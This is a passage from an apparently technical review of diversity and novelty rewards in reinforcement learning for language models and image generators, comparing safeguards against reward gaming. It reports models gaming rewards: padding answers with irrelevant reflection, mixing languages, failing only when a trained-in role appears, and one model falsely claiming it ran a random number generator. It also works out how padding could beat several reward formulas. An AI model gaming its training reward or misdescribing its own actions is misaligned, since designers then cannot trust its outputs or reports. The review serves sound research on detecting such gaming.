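The loss was worse on Dolly, a set of general instructions, where Chen and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. With α at 1, reducing γ from 1 to 0.1 doubled distinct-1 from 0.28 to 0.57 and cut the average quality score from 6.56 to 3.44. Even the best of ten responses got worse, falling from 8.74 to 6.38. A γ of 0.5 avoided all of this. It raised distinct-1 to 0.37, and quality was slightly higher, at 6.72. (Elsewhere the paper gives 5.92 instead of 6.56 for what appear to be the same settings, so its quality scores are only comparable within a table.)

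*Forty Shades of Blue* reports an even sharper threshold. MoDA puts a numbered role in each prompt, such as "You are role 3", and rewards responses for differing from those given under other roles. It measures these differences using sentence embeddings. The full method gives the diversity reward only when the response is good enough, but the paper also tests simpler versions that add the quality and diversity rewards together. The table shows average accuracy on seven general tests, with and without a role in the prompt.

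| Training | Accuracy with a role | Accuracy without a role | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-8B) | 56.6% | 62.9% | 0.145 |
| Added, diversity weight 1 | 68.0% | 67.4% | 0.204 |
| Added, diversity weight 10 | 5.7% | 64.5% | 0.976 |
| Added, diversity weight 100 | 5.4% | 61.6% | 0.970 |
| Diversity reward only | 10.7% | 61.1% | 0.993 |

At a weight of 10, the model gave extremely varied responses that almost never answered the question. This happened only when the prompt contained a role, as it had during training. Without a role, the model was slightly more accurate than before training, so an ordinary test of its abilities would not have revealed the failure.

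### What counts as different

Chen and colleagues show how much the choice of diversity measure matters by training models to recommend a city to visit, a task where almost any city is an acceptable answer. They asked each model for 100 recommendations. The model trained without a diversity bonus named Tokyo 97 times and New York 3 times. With a bonus for the average distance between pairs of answers, the model named New Orleans 48 times and Asheville 37 times. With a bonus for the determinant, it named eleven cities, though 45 of its answers were Budapest. The entropy of the three sets of answers was 0.13, 1.11 and 1.52 nats, respectively.

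Average distance can favour two clusters because it doesn't penalise duplicates enough. Suppose distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, and a model gives two pairs of identical answers, with a distance of 0.9 between the pairs. Four of the six distances are 0.9 and the other two are zero, so the average is 0.6. Four different answers that are each 0.55 apart average 0.55, so they earn a smaller bonus than the duplicates. Using the determinant reverses the order, because the logarithm of det(L + I), where L is the matrix of cosine similarities, is 2.19 for the duplicates and 2.52 for the four different answers.

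The determinant therefore removes one way of gaming the reward, but it doesn't measure whether a difference is relevant. In the arithmetic runs, it rewarded a problem about a dog for the same reason it rewarded a new city.

A diversity reward based on wording produced a different kind of irrelevant text. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) multiplied the reward for a correct answer by the share of its four-token sequences (roughly, four-word phrases) that appeared in no other answer to the same problem. A wrong answer earned nothing, however unusual it was. But the model often added text in another language or comments about the problem's difficulty. In one example, it gave its final answer to a geometry problem, then described what it had learned, predicted similar problems that might come up and rated its own performance.

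Adding self-reflection to a solution can raise its diversity score. If a solution has 300 four-token sequences and 60 of them are unique, its score is 60/300, or 0.2. Adding 200 sequences of self-reflection, all unique, raises the score to 260/500, or 0.52.

Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 23.4% pass@1 on four sets of competition problems after training on correctness alone, and 22.5% with the wording bonus. Pass@128 was 53.4% without the bonus and 54.5% with it. The gaming therefore did little measurable harm to accuracy, but the bonus also improved it little.

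The same bonus did better on open-ended requests, where a reward model scored the whole response. On AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares responses with those of a reference model, the bonus raised the length-adjusted win rate from 48.7% to 53.8%. Li and colleagues report the irrelevant text only in mathematics. This fits Chen and colleagues' explanation that gaming happens when the main reward does not depend on most of the response, although the two experiments also used different models and prompts.

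Li and colleagues' own method, DARLING, uses a trained classifier to decide whether two responses differ in meaning or, in mathematics, in strategy. With DARLING, the small model's pass@1 rose to 26.9% and its pass@128 to 61.0%. This is some of the better evidence that a diversity reward can improve accuracy. Since both DARLING and the wording bonus multiplied diversity by correctness, it also suggests that the wording bonus failed because of what it measured.

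Even so, some of the variety in DARLING's open-ended responses is of doubtful value. In one prompt, the user asks for a single shop that sells leather wallets and says they don't need to hear the reasoning. The original 70-billion-parameter Llama model answers "Amazon" four times. After training, it names three shops in four answers, one of them twice, and explains every choice at length. Li and colleagues count the different reasons for the repeated shop as meaningful diversity, but the user had asked not to hear them. Asked to pick a number, the trained model picks 53 twice in four answers and claims to have used a cryptographic random number generator, which it couldn't run. These few examples don't show how often DARLING adds unwanted explanations.

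### Novelty in research ideas

Research ideas are harder to assess than arithmetic because an unusual idea may be either original or useless. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives figures for LDC, a 2024 method with separate controls for an idea's novelty, feasibility and effectiveness. Raising the weight on novelty from 1 to 4 increased the novelty score from 6.4 to 7.3 and lowered the feasibility score from 6.1 to 4.9. This trade-off is not necessarily gaming, but a designer who looked only at novelty would miss the drop in feasibility.

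*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes an attempt to stop a model from repeating its research ideas. The reward for each new idea was reduced by its Jaccard similarity to ideas from the previous pass through the data (the number of tokens two texts share divided by the number that appear in either). This penalty is a novelty reward by the first section's definitions because it compares ideas with earlier ones. Similarity stayed steady during training, which the paper presents as a sign of continued exploration. But a model could keep similarity low by describing the same idea in different words, so the result is weak evidence that the ideas themselves kept changing.

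In one test in *Forty Shades of Blue*, a model is given earlier work and has to write the title and abstract of a plausible next paper. Training Qwen3-8B with DARLING on the paper's own mix of prompts raised the diversity of these abstracts from 0.155 to 0.541 and cut their quality score from 4.25 to 2.33. With the prompts that DARLING's designers had used, diversity rose only to 0.192 and quality fell only to 4.03. The training prompts can therefore matter a great deal, even when the reward is the same. DARLING was tested here as a rival method, so it may not have had its best settings. MoDA didn't solve the problem either, with a diversity of 0.176 and a quality score of 3.96 on the same test.

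## Safeguards compared: gates, caps, constraints and tests

Most of the repairs so far are specific to one method, but a few designs recur across control, language models and image generation. Designers reward diversity only when the task reward is high enough, limit the size of the bonus, multiply rewards instead of adding them, or measure novelty against a fixed model. Each design prevents some kinds of gaming but not others. The papers that propose these designs don't always test the safeguard separately from the rest of the method.

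### Paying only for success

A gate is a condition that a behaviour must meet before it earns a bonus. An early example is Lehman and Stanley's minimal criteria novelty search, which gives zero to any candidate that fails a basic requirement, such as staying inside a maze, however new its behaviour is.

In control, the usual condition is a return close to the best. A method called SMERL trains skills much as DIAYN does, but also uses the task reward and adds a condition to the diversity reward:

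task reward + α × [return ≥ R* − ε] × diversity reward

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, R* is an estimate of the best return, and ε is the shortfall the designer will accept. DOMiNO turns the same idea into a constraint by searching for the most varied set of policies in which every policy achieves at least a chosen fraction of the best return.

If the task is to run, this gate excludes the robot that collects a diversity reward by holding 50 slightly different poses, because a motionless robot gets almost no return. But a robot that runs well while holding one arm at 50 slightly different angles could still get the full diversity reward.

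For mathematics problems, the condition can be a correct answer. The method in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, called DIVER, uses

r + λ × min(d, 0.65) × r

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, d is the answer's diversity, and λ is 0.1 and shrinks during training. One version of d measures how much the wording differs from that of the other answers in the group. Another is the share of the answer's formulas that appear in no other answer.

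The paper tests the gate fairly directly by changing which answers receive the bonus. When wrong answers could earn it, alone or together with right ones, responses became extremely long and test accuracy fell sharply. Adding a length penalty to the version that gave all answers the bonus stopped the growth in length, but accuracy stayed poor. Only the version that limited the bonus to right answers avoided both problems.

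*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* also claims to prove that the bonus can't change which policies are best, but the argument fails. It treats the bonus as a series of rewards, one per token, for the change in diversity since the previous token. Such rewards leave the best policy unchanged only if their total doesn't depend on what the policy does. The paper's own derivation shows that they add up to the diversity of the finished answer, which does depend on the policy. The gate, rather than the proof, prevents wrong answers from outscoring right ones. With no gate and a λ of 2, a wrong answer with a diversity of 0.6 would receive 1.2, while a right answer identical to all the others would receive 1.

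A correctness gate checks only the answer, so the model trained on school arithmetic could have earned a gated bonus for its problem about a dog. DIVER's formula measure has the same gap, because adding formulas from an unrelated problem raises the share of unique formulas. There is some evidence that DIVER's model didn't do this often. A language model that judged responses on criteria including relevance and efficiency ranked DIVER's first or joint first in 76.4% of cases.

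Gates also don't help exploration until an answer passes them. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time and samples eight answers, all eight will be wrong 66% of the time, and a correctness gate then gives no bonus. The adaptive method AER instead gave its largest entropy bonus to such problems.

### A quality threshold for each prompt

Requests such as "write a metaphor about time" have no correct answer to check. MoDA, the method in *Forty Shades of Blue*, therefore asks whether a response is good enough compared with what the original model would have written. Before training, a reward model scores five of the original model's responses to each prompt. The threshold is

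lowest score + a × (highest score − average score)

where a is a constant that the designer chooses. A response that reaches the threshold earns a diversity reward based on its distance from the most similar response in its group. Every response also gets a quality reward, which levels off at high scores, and penalties for excessive length, switching language and faulty formatting.

In an invented example where the five scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and a is 0.5, the threshold is 3.5. A response can then qualify even if it is worse than the original model's average response. The gate also gives the model little reason to score above the threshold. MoDA's diversity weight is 100, so an increase of 0.01 in distance adds one point to the reward.

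The ablation described in the previous section is still the clearest evidence for any of these safeguards. Adding the two rewards without the gate, at a diversity weight of 100, produced a model that was right only 5.4% of the time when the prompt contained a role. With the gate and the same weight, accuracy was 71.6%. The gate also cut measured diversity from 0.970 to 0.257, but most of the variety it removed was probably worthless.

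The ablation doesn't remove the penalties, so it can't show how much they contributed, but they do seem to have been necessary. *Forty Shades of Blue* reports that without the language penalty, models sometimes gamed the reward by mixing languages. With GLM-4-9B the problem was severe enough that the researchers raised the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 100 (a table in the paper gives 10). The reward model must have been letting at least some of these responses through.

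Quality can fall even with the gate and the penalties in place. When Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning before answering, MoDA raised its diversity on NoveltyBench from 0.258 to 0.800, but its quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39. When the model answered directly, diversity and quality both improved.

### Caps

A cap limits how much of the main reward a model can give up for a bonus and still gain overall. DIVER's bonus can't exceed 0.1 × 0.65, or 0.065. A policy that is right 90% of the time and earns no bonus averages 0.9. A policy that earns the full bonus on every right answer would have to be right 84.5% of the time to match it. The model therefore loses reward overall if it gives up more than about 6% of its accuracy for the bonus. The paper doesn't test DIVER without the cap, so the evidence for the cap is this arithmetic.

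The cap is less effective under GRPO, which subtracts the group's average from each reward and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight answers to a problem are right, and four earn a bonus of 0.03 while the other four earn 0.06. After the division, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as for four wrong and four right answers. On problems the model always solves, the bonus therefore affects training as strongly as correctness does on problems it solves half the time, even when the cap is very low.

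One remedy is to leave out the division. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested this while training an image generator to produce legible text. The score from HPSv3, a model that predicts which images people prefer, rose from 8.11 to 8.32, and text accuracy barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.92. Before training, the generator had scored 9.70 on HPSv3, so this recovered only a small part of the loss.

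### Multiplying instead of adding

If a designer adds a quality reward to a diversity reward, a badly chosen weight can let one overwhelm the other. Multiplying them avoids the need for a weight. When the quality reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, multiplication also acts as a gate, because a wrong answer gets no reward however different it is from the others.

But multiplying the rewards can encourage a model to give up far more accuracy than a capped bonus does. If the reward is correctness times diversity, a policy that is right 90% of the time with a diversity of 0.3 earns 0.27, while one that is right only 50% of the time with a diversity of 0.6 earns 0.30. Under DIVER's formula, the first policy would earn 0.927 and the second 0.53. DARLING, from the previous section, multiplies the two rewards and still improved accuracy, so multiplication doesn't always lower accuracy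 in practice.

He and colleagues multiply the advantage instead of the reward. If A is an image's advantage and d is its distance from the most similar image in its group, the new advantage is

A × d if A is positive, and A otherwise

An image with a below-average reward has a negative advantage and gets no credit for being unusual. However, an image that games the main reward has a positive advantage, so it gets more credit if it is also unusual.

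The formula as printed mostly shrinks the advantage of good, varied images, although the paper says it amplifies it. The original generator's images were about 0.22 apart on average, and the nearest image must usually be closer than that. With d at 0.2, an advantage of +1 becomes +0.2, while −1 stays the same. Training then discourages bad images much more strongly than it encourages good ones, which might preserve variety by itself. A simple way to check would be to multiply every positive advantage by a fixed 0.2.

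He et al. report a run without the diversity term. In their second task, the reward depended on whether an image showed the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions.

| Training | Task score | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GARDO without the diversity term | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| Full GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

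The diversity term increased variety and slightly improved the HPSv3 score, but most of the recovery in HPSv3 came from the rest of the method. The paper doesn't test an additive diversity bonus, so it doesn't show that multiplying works better than adding.

Much of that recovery probably comes from a different sort of gate, which controls when a penalty applies. GARDO ranks each image in a batch by the training reward and by two other reward models. It then penalises departures from a reference generator only for the roughly 10% of images whose training-reward rank most exceeds their rank under the other two models. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 30% on the other two is a likely case of gaming. The penalty would miss images that all three models overrate.

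He and colleagues also include those two extra models among the "unseen" scores they use to test for gaming. HPSv3 is the more convincing measure because it does not have this overlap.

### Measuring novelty against a fixed model

A novelty reward compares outputs with a reference. If the reference is the current policy, it changes as the policy does. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, 2026) instead used a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning.

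Their 7-billion-parameter model first imitated solutions to logic puzzles, then practised on puzzles with reinforcement learning. Neither stage included mathematics, but the researchers tested the model on hard mathematics problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning made it calculate and check for longer without changing its approach. It also proposed tentative ideas about 70% less often and abandoned an approach about 80% less often. The novelty reward was meant to preserve the model's habits of proposing tentative ideas and abandoning approaches.

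For each correct solution, the frozen model calculates −ln p for every token, where p is the probability it gives that token. The novelty score s is the average of the 100 largest values. The bonus is

0.1 × (s − group average)/(group standard deviation)

where the fraction can't go above 2 or below −2, and the group includes only correct solutions to the same puzzle. This combines a gate, a cap and a fixed reference. A correct solution can gain or lose at most 0.2, and unless the cap applies, the bonuses within a group add up to zero. The model therefore can't raise its average reward by making every correct solution more unusual.

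A single solution can still beat the others by adding random tokens. The researchers used only the 100 most surprising tokens because an average over about 25,000 tokens hardly varied between solutions, but this also makes the score easy to change. If those 100 tokens average 4 nats and the model adds 100 random tokens that each score 12, the novelty score triples, while the average over the whole solution rises by only about 0.05. Adding text to the end of a solution can never lower the score, because a new token enters the top 100 only if it scores higher than one already there.

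The table shows results on mathematics, and on Bridges, one of the four training puzzles.

| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@32 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@32 | Bridges, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.7% | 23.0% | 27.0% | 73.1% | 28.0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.8% | 29.0% | 29.6% | 75.4% | 79.5% |
| With the novelty reward | 3.2% | 36.0% | 28.5% | 76.7% | 46.0% |

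The main result, a seven-point gain in pass@32 on hard problems, is weaker than it looks. Both models solved the same 20 of the 100 problems, the novelty model alone solved another 16, and the ordinary model alone solved another 9. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 9 would occur about 23% of the time. The novelty results also come from the checkpoint that did best on mathematics, which biases them upward. On Bridges, the novelty reward erased more than half of the improvement from reinforcement learning, although it helped on two of the other three puzzles.

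Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that the gain came from the model's ability to change course. On the 16 problems that only the novelty model solved, the patterns they associate with changing course appeared in 3 of 24 successful solutions and 8 of 488 failed ones. The rate was much higher among the successful solutions, but 21 of the 24 didn't contain the patterns.

The researchers chose the novelty reward after small pilot experiments. An ordinary entropy bonus performed as well at that scale but was less stable, and variants of the method in *Reasoning with Exploration*, which reinforces uncertain tokens more strongly, did worse than no bonus. The researchers say the pilots were meant to help choose a method and weren't a definitive comparison. They report no full-scale run without the correctness gate, without the cap or with a moving reference, so it isn't clear which of these safeguards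 mattered, or whether an entropy bonus would have done as well.

### The same padded answer under each reward

A worked example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and has a diversity of 0.4. Adding 200 tokens of irrelevant text raises its diversity to 0.65, so with a diversity weight of 1, the extra text earns 0.25. The table gives the total reward under several designs. (All the numbers are invented except DIVER's weight and cap. The length penalties count only the 200 extra tokens.)

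| Reward | Right answer | Right answer with irrelevant text | Wrong answer with irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness plus diversity | 1.40 | 1.65 | 0.65 |
| Diversity only if correct | 1.40 | 1.65 | 0 |
| DIVER, with a weight of 0.1 and a cap | 1.04 | 1.065 | 0 |
| Correctness times diversity | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Diversity only if correct, minus 0.001 per token | 1.40 | 1.45 | −0.20 |
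| Diversity only if correct, minus 0.002 per token | 1.40 | 1.25 | −0.40 |

Every design except the first stops the wrong answer from earning a bonus, but only the last removes the incentive to add irrelevant text to a right answer. To do so, its penalty must exceed 0.25/200, or 0.00125 per token. At 0.002 per token, however, the penalty for 500 tokens of necessary reasoning equals the reward for a right answer.

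A designer could exempt the reasoning by penalizing only text after the final answer, but the model could then put the irrelevant text before the answer. A quality gate can do better if its reward model scores the whole response and puts the padded version below the threshold. If the padded version still clears the threshold, it receives the diversity reward.

### Constraints on useful entropy

Taricco's review proposes replacing the entropy bonus with limits. Training would maximise the average return, subject to three conditions:

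- useful entropy stays above a minimum
- the policy stays close enough to actions that the data supports
- calibration error stays below a maximum

A minimum has the advantage that a policy gains nothing from entropy above it. But the policy will still tend to meet the minimum in the easiest way. A language model can meet a minimum on average entropy by varying synonyms. If the minimum applies in every state, it can rule out the right action in states that require precision, such as the good state of the toy control problem.

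The safeguard therefore depends mostly on measuring whether uncertainty is useful. One way would be to stop a solution at an uncertain token, force each of the two most likely choices, and sample several continuations from each. If neither the answers nor the methods differ between the two choices, the uncertainty at that token wasn't useful. Testing 20 tokens this way, with eight continuations per choice, would require 320 extra responses for a single solution.

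The other two conditions also depend on estimates. Calibration requires problems with known answers, and the designer has to decide how to group them. Support requires a model of which actions the dataset covers, and that model can be wrong about unfamiliar actions for the same reasons the critic can.

Taricco also suggests a cheaper measure, role-weighted entropy, which weights the entropy at each token according to the token's role in the reasoning:

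Σ w(role of token t) × H(t)

Here H(t) is the entropy at token t. A designer might give planning a weight of 1 and wording a weight of 0, to count choices between methods and ignore choices between synonyms.

This would need a program that recognises roles. Maniparambil and colleagues built something close, a classifier that sorts passages of reasoning into nine types, such as planning, computing, checking and backtracking. The language models that supplied its labels agreed 86% of the time, and the classifier scored 0.80 out of 1 against their consensus. That may be good enough for analysis, which was its only use. Training never rewarded the model based on the classifier's output, so it did not push the model to produce text that the classifier would mislabel.

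A role-weighted reward would create that incentive. Suppose a model varies its wording at 20 points, with two equally likely options each time, inside sentences like "Let me try another approach". If the classifier labels those sentences as planning, the wording choices contribute 13.9 nats, while a real choice between two methods contributes 0.693 nats. The model could collect the larger amount without changing its method.

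### Tests to run

None of these safeguards rules out every kind of gaming, so a designer also needs measurements that aren't part of the training reward. Each test in the table can reveal a different fault.

| Test | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Accuracy with the same total number of tokens | Longer responses that do better only because they use more computation |
| Pass@1 together with pass@k | Variety gained at the cost of reliable answers, or the reverse |
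| Share of repeated phrases | Padding by repetition, though not padding with new irrelevant text |
| Diversity of methods, ignoring text that doesn't affect the answer | Idle randomness in wording, and irrelevant additions |
| Calibration of the final answers | Varied wording combined with overconfident answers |
| Share of unsupported actions | A policy that relies on the critic where it has no data |
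| Several random seeds | A gain that comes from luck, or a method that sometimes collapses |
| An otherwise identical run without the bonus | A bonus that does nothing, or a gain that comes from another part of the method |

The diversity test is easy to get wrong. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* compares its two measures with two others, one based on a language model's internal representations and one on text embeddings. All four rank the training methods in the same order, which the paper takes as evidence that they capture differences in meaning. But an unrelated problem about a dog would probably count as a difference on all four, so their agreement doesn't show that the differences are relevant.

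The same comparison shows why a designer shouldn't look at diversity alone. The GRPO baseline had the highest wording diversity, at 0.805, but the lowest pass@1, at 40.7%, and a pass@8 of 57.4%. DIVER's model had a lower diversity of 0.702 but scored higher on both pass@1 (43.1%) and pass@8 (60.8%).

Quality and diversity should also be measured on the same outputs. In its main comparison on open-ended prompts, *Forty Shades of Blue* measures diversity with a role in the prompt, but measures quality as accuracy on other tests, without a role. A model that answered badly only when given a role could therefore score well on both. Only the paper's ablation also reports accuracy with a role.

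To test for unsupported actions, the designer should use a measure of support that was not used in training, because the policy may have learned to exploit errors in the training measure. Even then, the test shows only that the policy relies on guesses, which may be correct.

The run without the bonus should otherwise match the run with it, including in the amount of training and how the designer chooses a checkpoint. Another run could give bonuses of the same size to randomly chosen correct answers. If that run does as well as the one with the real bonus, the gain doesn't come from rewarding diversity.
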